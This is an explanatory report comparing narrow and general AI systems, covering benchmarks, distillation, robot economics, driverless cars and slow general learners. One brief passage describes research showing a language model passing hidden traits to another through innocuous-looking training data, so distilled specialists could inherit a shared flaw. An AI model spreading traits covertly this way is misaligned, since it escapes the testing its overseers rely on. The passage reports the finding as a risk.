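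Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that exploited growing computing power eventually outperformed these programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about methods, though people often cite it against specialised AI. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 used a general method, massive search, but could only play chess. Sutton's examples therefore count against narrow systems that depend on hand-written expertise, but not against a small network that learns one job from plenty of data.

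BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model for the financial industry, provides a more direct test. Its developers set out to learn whether training on high-quality financial data would give better results on financial tasks (*BloombergGPT*, 2023). Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published results with those of GPT-4, which had no special financial training, and those of small models that other researchers had each trained for a single task.

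| Task (scores out of 100) | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Best small task-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about financial reports in conversation | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations in contracts | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |

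GPT-4 beat the finance model on three of these four tasks, by a wide margin where the answer required calculation. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's larger size explains some of its lead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation. Still, it shows how quickly a bigger general model can overtake an expensive model built for a whole industry.

The small models did much better, beating GPT-4 at classifying headlines, finding names, and a fifth task, identifying how the people and companies in a filing are related. But they could be brittle. The name-finding model trained on similar financial contracts scored 82.7, while the same type of model trained on general text scored only 17.2. In 2023, then, the best candidates for narrow systems were repetitive labelling tasks with stable inputs.

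### Which systems lead in 2026

General models now lead in programming and mathematics. A Google model performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, and technology from the same broad family produced the recent results on the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems. The agents that score best on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects also run on general models.

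The picture is more mixed in the natural sciences. AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, changed biology. It learned from a large body of measured protein structures, and narrow systems are most likely to keep an advantage in fields that have data of this kind. A general model can also use such a system as a tool, so the two can complement each other as well as compete.

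There is little direct evidence about what businesses buy. Belcak and colleagues conceded in 2025 that new agents still relied on general models. They blamed heavy investment in centralised computing, tests that reward generality and a lack of publicity for small models. Firms may also choose general models because they can start using one the same day, without collecting data or hiring specialists. In *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper*, Edwards (2025) reports that people in the industry expect a shift towards small, specialised agents that can run on laptops. Some of those making this prediction may have such products to sell.

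### Reliability on simple tasks

General models still make mistakes on easy tasks, which gives narrow systems a chance to compete. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. Models answered each question six times, without tools, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each.

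The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers in a group had to be right, they averaged 86%, because small error rates add up. If the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had made its errors independently at its average rate of 2.2%, it would have gotten every answer right in only about 70% of the groups. It did so in 92%, because its errors clustered on a few questions. Clustered errors are easier for a business to manage, since it can find the troublesome cases through testing and send them to a person.

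Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, so the best models made fewer mistakes than a typical person. The models also made different mistakes. People did best on questions about images, where the models did worst.

Kelly and colleagues did not test any narrow systems, but their results suggest where one might do better. Making a model smaller does not help by itself. The two weakest models, both small general ones, got every answer right in only 19% and 26% of the groups. Small models also made most of the slips in simple text procedures, and sometimes worked out the correct result before writing down a different one. Ordinary software can count letters or sort a list without error, so the best remedy for these slips may be to let a general model use it.

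A specialised system has more to offer in vision. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and a firm cannot fix such errors just by paying for more reasoning. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision. A system trained to count one product under one fixed camera would face far less variety and would probably be more reliable, at least until the product or the lighting changed.

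Driverless cars and task-specific robots rely on the same advantage in the physical world.

### Specialists made from general models

Many future narrow systems will probably be trained to copy part of what a general system does. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger model's outputs. Belcak and colleagues suggest this as an optional step in converting an agent, and Drexler listed it in 2019 as a way to limit how much information a system contains.

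In an economy of distilled specialists, a different narrow system would still do each job, but many kinds of work could become automatable at almost the same time. With a general model as the teacher, developers would do most of the development once and could then add each task with little extra work. If they had to train every system from scratch, each task would need its own research and data, and automation would advance one task at a time.

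How narrow such an economy really is depends mostly on how long it takes to add a task. If a firm can get a new specialist system by the next day, it effectively has a general worker made of many parts, and the economy is narrow only in a technical sense. If each specialist needs months of data collection and testing, people will go on doing most unusual work. Belcak and colleagues say that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours on graphics chips, which points towards the first outcome. But their method starts with thousands of records of a large model doing the task, so a general system can already do that work and the specialist only lowers the cost.

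Distilled specialists would also depend on the few companies that can afford to train leading general models, and might inherit those models' defects. *Subliminal Learning* found that one language model can pass traits to another through hidden signals in training data, even when the data consist only of numbers. A thousand specialists distilled from one model could therefore share a flaw that might not show up if each were tested only on its own task.

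## Robots that change work before general software does

A robot trained for one job is a narrow AI system with a body. In this scenario, such robots take over physical tasks like sorting parcels and folding towels, while people keep most desk work. Warehouses, laundries and factories change a great deal, but each new job needs its own data, equipment and testing, so no general-purpose robot worker emerges.

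This scenario can last only if robots become cheap and dependable enough for simple jobs and nobody finds a quick way to teach them the rest. Software must also stay too specialised or unreliable to take over office work first. That last assumption weakened in autumn 2026, when a general language model began to control robots directly, before specialised robots had spread widely.

### The path in "Android Dreams"

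*Android Dreams*, an essay published on November 13, 2025, tells a story of robotics from 2023 to 2045, using invented companies to represent types of real ones. Its author had worked on Tesla's Optimus robot and at the start-up Dyna Robotics.

One of these companies, Waytek, buys cheap Chinese hardware, records people operating it by remote control and trains a model to imitate them. In 2026, its robots sort packages at 80% of human performance. Waytek charges for each hour of robot work, so its customers don't have to buy or maintain the robots. Practice on the job raises the robots' speed to 95% of a person's. By 2030, more than 100,000 of them work in a few trades such as laundry folding, basic food processing and parcel sorting, and people still step in when one gets stuck.

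Waytek then has trouble expanding. Automating one job takes months of data collection, and reaching general ability by the same method would take more than ten years and tens of billions of dollars. A rival gets further by learning from video of people at work, which lets it expand into manufacturing and farming. Finally, an AI laboratory works out how to learn actions from ordinary video and combines this with long-term memory to achieve embodied general intelligence, a robot's ability to do most physical tasks in unfamiliar places. In the launch post, which Gold quotes in *AI for robots future predictions*, the author expects embodied general intelligence by 2031 and more robots than humans by 2045.

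By 2045 in this story, AI-controlled robots account for half of world GDP and unemployment is heading towards 90%, which is a general-purpose transformation. There would be no such transformation if the essay's first stage continued indefinitely, with Waytek and its imitators automating jobs one at a time and nobody developing the general method.

In the essay, robots don't stay ahead of software for long, either. Researchers working on computer agents remove the last obstacle to human-level virtual AI in 2029, and general robots depend on that breakthrough. Robots would therefore keep their lead only if software fell short of the author's expectations.

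### How robots learn

Language models can learn from the internet because people had already put an enormous amount of text there, and text is what the models have to produce. Nobody has kept a comparable record of physical work, so robot developers have to create most of the data they need. A video of a cook shows where the hands go but not how hard they press, and it contains none of the motor commands a robot would need to do the same. *Android Dreams* puts the largest dataset of robot actions at less than 0.01% of the size of a leading language model's training data.

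The most direct way to collect training data for a robot is remote operation, in which a person steers the robot while a computer records the camera images and movements. A model can then learn to imitate the recordings. In 2023, Google researchers took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, took an instruction and a camera image as input and output the position and rotation of the robot's gripper (Williams 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Researchers call this kind of system a vision-language-action model.

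Remote operation produces data that fit the robot exactly, but an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's labour. The equipment costs about $40,000, according to *Android Dreams*. A wearable frame that records a worker's movements costs about $5,000. Filming people at their normal jobs needs only two to four cameras at $75 each, but the developer must then infer the movements from the images and translate them for a robot with different hands.

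Simulation lets a robot practise without breaking anything. Conventional simulators don't reproduce messy real surroundings well, so *Android Dreams* predicts that companies will replace them with world models, which are neural networks trained on robot recordings to generate the likely result of each action. A world model still needs many recordings from the setting it imitates.

Trial and error on real robots avoids these inaccuracies but is slow. A robot that takes 30 seconds per attempt could make about a million attempts in a year of running nonstop, so a billion attempts would take a thousand robots a year. A company with a large working fleet gets this practice as a by-product, which would give early leaders like Waytek an advantage in the jobs their robots already do.

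The roboticist Rodney Brooks (*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, 2026) thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. In his January 2026 scorecard of predictions, he forecasts that the dexterity of deployed robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Part of his case is that human hands depend on a rich sense of touch, which engineers lack the sensors to record. The usual reply, raised in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, is that other sensors could compensate, much as radar and laser scanners make up for the weaknesses of cameras in driverless cars.

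### General models take the controls

Until recently, language models mostly planned what a robot should do and left the movement to other software. Google's SayCan, from 2022, could work out that cleaning up a spill meant first fetching a rag, but it needed a separate program to pick the rag up. GPT-6 Astra can specify a robot gripper's positions itself. According to Williams, it briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of models built for robots.

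Progress since then has been fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% two months later, according to the Chinese technology report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026). The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

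Researchers at Caltech and Stanford gave Astra a spatial memory and a library of movement skills, then had it tidy a kitchen by controlling a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. They did not train it for that kitchen. The demonstration was slow, and the team sped up the video considerably, as 智东西 notes in *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026).

Handling objects remains much harder than walking or planning. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated Unitree humanoid. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored runs and was perfect at playing a toy piano. Together, all the models tested put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 runs, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

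Speed and price are just as limiting. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) describes a test in which the original Astra took 18.56 seconds to make one decision. Putting a pen into a holder took it four hours and cost $55. By comparison, the loading step on a BMW production line takes 37 seconds.

Other set-ups are cheaper. Toropov (2026) reports in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* that each attempt at picking out objects cost about $5 in tests by the data company Toloka. A worker paid $30 an hour earns 31 cents in 37 seconds. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the $5 cost would fall to 31 cents in two years, although the delays might last longer.

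A general model can also help a specialised one. In another test that 数智前线 reports, Astra chose among movements that a robot model proposed, and the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without retraining. Williams expects engineers to use Astra to generate simulations and training data too.

Researchers disagree about whether one large model could handle both a robot's reasoning and its movement. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that it could. Zeyu Shen, at Princeton, thinks such models are too slow to react to sudden changes. They are also far too large to run on board, so a robot would probably still need a small local model in case its connection failed. Wang Xingxing, who founded Unitree and sells its robots, says his biggest mistake was not believing enough in AI, and thinks robots might tidy rooms on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

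If general models overcome these limits, the main reason to expect this scenario disappears. A robot that can attempt a new job after an instruction and a few practice runs does not need months of data collection for each job. Robots would then spread because general software had improved. The first stage of *Android Dreams* could still last if controlling robots with general models stays slow and expensive, or if delicate handling needs data that those models don't have.

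### Humanoid robots at work

Estimates of how many humanoids companies shipped in 2025 vary widely. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and the market research company IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000 shipments.

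Estimates of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 disagree even more. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100. IDC counted nearly 25,000, 432% more than a year earlier, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

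All of them show rapid growth. In the newest figures, from Counterpoint and reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), humanoid robot shipments exceeded 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026.

Shipments are a poor measure of how much work robots do, though. IDC estimates that more than 85% of the humanoids deployed in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Manufacturing took 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and warehousing 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). That amounts to about 4,000 robots. Shops, theme parks and public venues drove much of the growth in the third quarter.

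TechNode reports a very different split, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of shipments, though "commercial" may well include the shops and theme parks. Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of installations in 2027, so their combined share would have to grow about fourfold in little more than a year.

Figure, an American start-up, has published some results from its Figure 02 robot, which worked on a production line at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. The company later replaced that model with the Figure 03. By Figure's own count, the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. That is about seven months of full-time work for one person, at roughly 72 parts an hour. The company also says the robot contributed to more than 30,000 cars, but this means only that the cars contain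 parts it loaded. These numbers don't show whether the robot was cheaper than a worker or an ordinary industrial arm.

Tesla has achieved less. At the start of 2025, Elon Musk predicted that the company would build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year and put them to use. In January 2026, he admitted that none was doing "useful work" in Tesla's factories, according to Shimabukuro (2026).

Simpler machines have a much longer record. A Sawyer, a legless robot from a company Brooks founded, ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory before it shut down in late 2025. That is 28 times as long as the Figure 02 ran at BMW.

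### What an hour of robot work costs

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and lasts 15,000 working hours, which comes to $3.33 an hour. Upkeep adds $1.67, and a supervisor who earns $30 an hour and looks after five robots adds $6 per robot, so an hour of robot time costs $11. If the robot works at half human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human work costs $22.

These inputs are illustrative, and the table changes one at a time.

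| Change | Cost per robot-hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11.00 | $22.00 |
| Robot costs $10,000 | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| One supervisor looks after 20 robots | $6.50 | $13.00 |
| Robot works at 95% of human speed | $11.00 | $11.58 |
| Robot lasts only 3,000 hours | $24.33 | $48.67 |
| Every robot needs its own operator | $35.00 | $70.00 |

At $22, the robot would cost less than a $30 worker but more than a $20 one. Making the hardware 80% cheaper would reduce the robot's cost by only about a quarter. *Android Dreams* assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, so even that 80% cut would take about seven doublings. Greater speed or independence would save more, and both depend largely on software.

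Durability also matters a great deal, because a robot that wears out after 3,000 hours costs more per hour than most of the people it might replace. Full-time remote operation is even less economical, since the employer pays for both the operator and the robot and gets half the work. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every company planning to put humanoids in homes intended to use remote operators. Remote operation could make sense for collecting training data, but not as a lasting business at these prices.

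The calculation leaves out the cost of setting up a robot in a new workplace, which would hit small businesses hardest. *Android Dreams* assumes that this setup takes as much time as the AI itself.

### Driverless cars as the mature case

Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, shows what can happen once a specialised robot works well. Brooks attended a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo cars in 2012. By November 2026, the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. Its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

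On November 11, however, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

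The crash figures are consistent with the ban, because a driverless car can be safer than a person on average and still perform badly in an unusual situation that most people would handle easily. Because the cars share software, the same mistake can happen across the fleet, and regulators may respond by restricting all of them, whereas a human driver's mistake seldom affects anyone else's licence.

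Waymo also still depends on people. Brooks describes customer agents, remote staff who advise the cars, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A company that staffs for an ordinary day can have too few people when many of its robots need help at once.

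Despite these problems, Waymo has moved beyond demonstrations, though only in one trade, after decades of work by many researchers and with a very rich owner. Other specialised robots may advance faster, since conditions are easier to control in a laundry than on a street. But few of them will have a market as large as taxis to fund their development.

### How fast robots could spread

If yearly installations of humanoids started at 16,000 in 2025 and doubled every year, they would reach 10 million after about nine years. IDC's forecast of more than 510,000 shipments in 2030 implies nearly the same pace. Counterpoint Research projects faster growth in 2026, to over 50,000, but a single year of tripling would bring the 10 million mark forward by only about seven months.

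Small differences in growth rate matter more the longer they last. Brooks admits that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him by sustaining 38% annual growth in total launches for eight years, which he considers very high for any complex technology. At that rate, humanoid installations would take 20 years to reach 10 million. For robots to outnumber people by 2045, as *Android Dreams* predicts, installations would have to double every year for about 18 years.

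Brooks argues that people confuse four time scales. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype about it can spread much faster. A well-engineered product typically takes at least 20 years to reach mass use if it is software, and longer if it is hardware. Reshaping the world economy takes more than 50 years of use at scale. Brooks co-founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake in scepticism about humanoids, but he also has more experience than most in getting robots into homes and factories.

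His history may be a poor guide if robots can help build robots. *Android Dreams* estimates that actuators, the motorised joints, make up 30% to 50% of a robot's cost, and that human labour accounts for about 60% of the cost of making them. Automating that labour could therefore remove up to 30% of a robot's cost. But the author expects this feedback to take 10 to 15 years to become powerful, because factories and raw materials would still limit production.

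Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debated a more extreme milestone. They asked when AI systems and their robots could run every mine, power station and chip factory they depend on, so that their numbers could keep growing if all humans died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20.

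They disagree partly about whether robots are limited more by their software or their hardware. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem. If she is right, better AI could make existing machines useful quite suddenly. She expects the automation of physical work to follow the same pattern as that of mental work. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together once they were trained on a broad enough range of text.

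Lee doubts that current robot hands are good enough, and he worries even more about repairs. A humanoid whose elbow motor fails after a week is useless to most employers, even if it is highly intelligent. He also recalls seeing sidewalk delivery robots six years earlier that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but they are still not everywhere.

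One way to separate these explanations is to have a person operate the same robot. If the person can do a task that the AI cannot, the software is at fault. Brooks complains that companies rely on remote operators whenever they demonstrate handling in person, which suggests that current robot hardware is capable of more than current software can make it do. The autumn results with Astra also suggest this, since success rates doubled without a change in hardware. But neither observation shows that the robots would survive years of daily use.

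Cotra and Lee are closer on the speed of manufacturing than their dates suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion practical robots. Yearly doubling from 16,000 would produce 100 million in about 12 years and a billion in about 15, both within his range. But he doesn't think that period has begun, because no such prototype exists.

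In the meantime, Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, with a person nearby to bring parts and handle breakdowns. These machines might automate 95% to 99% of a job. That is close to the permanent first stage of *Android Dreams*, and it could raise output a great deal while leaving people in almost every workplace, though the tasks left to them might limit growth. Brooks also expects the successful "humanoids" to end up with wheels, grippers and as many arms as the job requires.

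Lee says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. Shipments are now rising very rapidly, but most of the robots shipped so far have gone to shows, classrooms and laboratories, whereas Lee had in mind cheap, reliable robots that do useful work.

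## General learners that start with little knowledge and learn slowly

In *Android Dreams*, fictional robot makers spend months gathering data for each new job because nobody knows a general way to teach a machine. In this scenario, somebody finds one. The new system can learn almost any job, but it starts without the store of knowledge that language models have. At a law firm, it would be like a bright school-leaver who watches lawyers at work, drafts a lease badly and tries again after each correction. It might take years to become useful. It wouldn't count as AGI on release because it couldn't yet do most economically valuable work.

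The scenario lasts only while the system learns slowly and has little knowledge. Both conditions could easily fail, because a company can copy software once it has learned a job, and language models already contain much of the knowledge the system lacks.

### Learning from experience

Several researchers have proposed something like this learner, though none predicts quite this future. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond human ability, and that developers will soon use up the most valuable human data. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

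Such an agent would have one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations, so what it learned in March could still guide it in October. Its rewards would come from measured outcomes rather than a person's opinion of its answers. A health assistant could learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. The agent would also build a world model and correct it whenever its predictions were wrong. If a user asked to get fitter, a separate neural network would turn that goal into a reward that combined several measurements, and adjust the combination if the user was unhappy with the results.

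Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero learned from experience in this way, but they never moved from closed games to open-ended work. AlphaProof, a more recent example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. Silver and Sutton also allow an agent to use a language model's computations when it plans, so their learner need not start with little knowledge.

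Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to this scenario in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He questioned the idea that AGI would be a finished mind that already knows every job. He compared a future system to a gifted, eager fifteen-year-old who knows rather little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor after release. He expected such a learner in 5 to 20 years, and thought its wide use could bring very rapid economic growth.

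Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed a design centred on a world model. The model predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next, instead of every pixel or word, so it can ignore unpredictable details. In June 2025, his group at Meta described a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2. It needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple pick-and-place movements in unfamiliar laboratories, because it had already been trained on more than a million hours of internet video, which is over a century of footage.

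### What the new companies have shown

Investors have backed these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this Europe's largest seed investment. In June, the company chose Google's cloud to supply computing power for its "superlearners", according to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. By September it had hired six senior people, whom it calls cofounders. Three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II.

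Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). A human brain uses roughly the same amount of power. His new Oak Lab hopes to create the 20-watt agent one day (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). The blog post *Beyond scaling* (2026) reports that $1.03 billion is invested in LeCun's view that language models are the wrong approach. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which Kahn lists among the same generation of laboratories.

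By the autumn, these companies had announced mostly funding, hardware and staff rather than a working general learner. The funding shows that serious people expect the approach to work, but not how fast such a system would learn.

### Reasoning without a store of knowledge

A much smaller project has produced results. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a neural network with 7 million parameters. DeepSeek R1, one of the language models the paper compares it with, has about 96,000 times as many.

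The network works on three things: the question (x), its current answer (y) and a scratchpad of numbers (z). It first updates the scratchpad six times, using all three, and then uses the scratchpad to revise the answer:

- z ← f(x + y + z), six times
- y ← f(y + z), once

Here f is the same two-layer network throughout. It goes through this cycle three times per round for 16 rounds, for a total of 336 updates per puzzle. During training, a program compares the answer with the correct one after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it currently has. Repetition takes the place of the extra layers in a larger model. A four-layer version with about the same amount of computation scored 79.5% on Sudoku, compared with 87.4% for the two-layer network. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that bigger networks fit the small training set too closely.

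Three language models she used for comparison, including DeepSeek R1, solved none of the same very hard Sudokus. The tiny network also solved 85.3% of large mazes. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Training the network on Sudoku took less than 36 hours on a single graphics chip.

The network often gets stuck on a wrong answer. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) added random noise to the scratchpad, ran 100 attempts in parallel and kept the one that the network rated most likely to be correct. This raised the Sudoku score to 98.75% without retraining. On five types of pencil puzzle, the network reached 91.2% for about a tenth of a cent per puzzle, while 55.1% of the same puzzles were solved by at least one of seven leading language models from around the start of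 2026. However, the test had only 49 puzzles, and the network had trained on those puzzle types. On ARC-AGI-2, with the usual two tries, the noise made no difference.

These results show that a network can reason at length about a small, closed world with unusually little compute and no other knowledge. They are much weaker evidence about general learning, because the system is so far narrow. It needs correct answers to train on, gives only one answer to each question and cannot hold a conversation. The version that did best on Sudoku scored zero on mazes. The network also learns slowly by human standards. It trained on 1,000 Sudokus, each shuffled in up to 1,000 ways, whereas a person can pick up the rules from a paragraph.

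### The apprenticeship calculation

Suppose a trade takes a person 10,000 hours to learn, or almost five years at 40 hours a week. A machine that learned just as much per hour but practised all 168 hours of the week would finish in about 60 weeks. Its owner could then make as many copies as the available hardware could run. A thousand such machines could study a thousand trades at once, so most common occupations might have a trained system after about 60 weeks.

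Learning at a human pace would delay a transformation by only a year or two. To delay it for decades, a machine would have to learn much more slowly than people do.

Some AI systems learn slowly. The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) gives the example of AlphaStar, which learned from records of human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft II against itself. Even with a generous estimate of 23 years of practice for a human professional, the person learned more than 2,500 times faster. People also kept adapting after AlphaStar had stopped learning, and some top players suspected that its opponents had worked out how to beat it. The comparison is a little unfair, since a human player starts with an evolved brain and years of general experience. The post also relies on the claim that language models had never produced a correct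 new idea. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since refuted that claim, but it does not change the gap in learning speed.

The next table shows how long it would take to gather enough experience for one trade at different learning speeds. The last column assumes that learners can pool everything they learn without loss.

| Learning speed | Experience needed | One learner, day and night | 1,000 learners that pool |
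|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 10,000 hours | 60 weeks | 10 hours |
| 10 times slower | 100,000 hours | 11 years | 4 days |
| 100 times slower | 1 million hours | 114 years | 6 weeks |
| 2,500 times slower | 25 million hours | 2,850 years | 2.9 years |

If copies could perfectly pool what they learn, even a learner as inefficient as AlphaStar would need only about three years, so whether copies can share their learning matters more than how quickly each copy learns.

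### What could keep learning slow

Some real-world feedback cannot be sped up. DeepMind could give AlphaStar 60,000 years of practice by running many simulated games at once, but a farmer gets only one harvest a year. A thousand learners on separate farms could observe a thousand harvests in one autumn. This helps only if their experiments do not depend on one another. If each experiment builds on the previous season's result, twenty rounds take twenty years, however many copies of the learner take part. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about new drugs, which need trials that cannot be finished overnight, and suggest that such delays could naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

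This constraint would affect some trades much more than others. A programmer often finds out within seconds whether a change works, while a teacher may wait years to see how a pupil turns out. Better simulators could shorten some of these delays, but Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed doubt that simulation can replace experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

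Knowledge specific to one firm, such as which client always pays late or how refunds are labeled in the old database, is a serious obstacle only for a very inefficient learner. Suppose it accounts for 1,000 of the 10,000 hours of learning. A copy that already knew the trade and learned as fast as a person would need six weeks at each new firm, running around the clock. If an employee who costs $50 an hour had to supervise a tenth of that time, the teaching would cost $5,000, which most employers would happily pay. If the copy learned 100 times more slowly, it would need 11 years and $500,000 of supervision. Pooling what copies learn at different firms would not help, because other firms do not have that knowledge.

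The last obstacle is technical. A neural network can lose old skills when it learns something new, because learning changes the same parameters that store those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Similarly, if one copy has learned insurance and another has learned plumbing, merging them by averaging their parameters could damage both skills. The copies' owner could instead train a single new model on all the raw records, but rival banks, for example, would be reluctant to hand theirs over.

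Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that repeatedly resets a few of a network's least useful units. The published work on the algorithm mainly addresses a different problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. The work is promising, but it doesn't show that thousands of copies of a learner could merge years of separate experience.

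### Two speeds in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a detailed scenario from November 2025, has two branches, one with a data-efficient learner and one with a learner that depends on experience at work. Its author, who also worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, wrote it over three Sundays and calls it "not very well-researched", but also considers it close to the most likely future. The branches are identical until late 2032. AI companies compete to deploy their products widely because feedback from users improves the next model. By 2032, AI does about half of the tasks that made up the 2024 economy, and American unemployment has reached 10%.

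In the fast branch, AI systems that have automated research discover "brain-like algorithms" in April 2033 that need about a thousandth as much data as previous methods. The leading company spends the next few months working out how to make the new system care about people. The company then starts training it, and within days the system outperforms top human experts. By the end of the summer, it is far more intelligent than any person.

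In the slow branch, a company finds an efficient way in early 2033 for its AIs to learn on the job. The algorithm combines what different copies learn without making the model worse, so every deployed system helps train the others. Progress then depends on how much experience the copies collect. The AIs' judgement about which research to pursue starts at around the 30th percentile of researchers at AI companies and passes the 90th during 2034. Superintelligence arrives in mid-2035. The author thinks this slower path would allow more time to make AI safe and would favour China, which would have more robots and people to generate experience.

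The two branches reach superintelligence only about two years apart. Continual learning in the slow branch is limited by data, but it still spreads quickly because the author assumes that merging works and that millions of copies are already in use. The learners also start with substantial knowledge. In both branches, the new method comes from laboratories whose models already do much of the world's office work, so a general-purpose transformation is well under way before the breakthrough. Turning the slow branch into the apprenticeship scenario would require removing both the merging and the earlier knowledge.

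### The dispute over new paradigms

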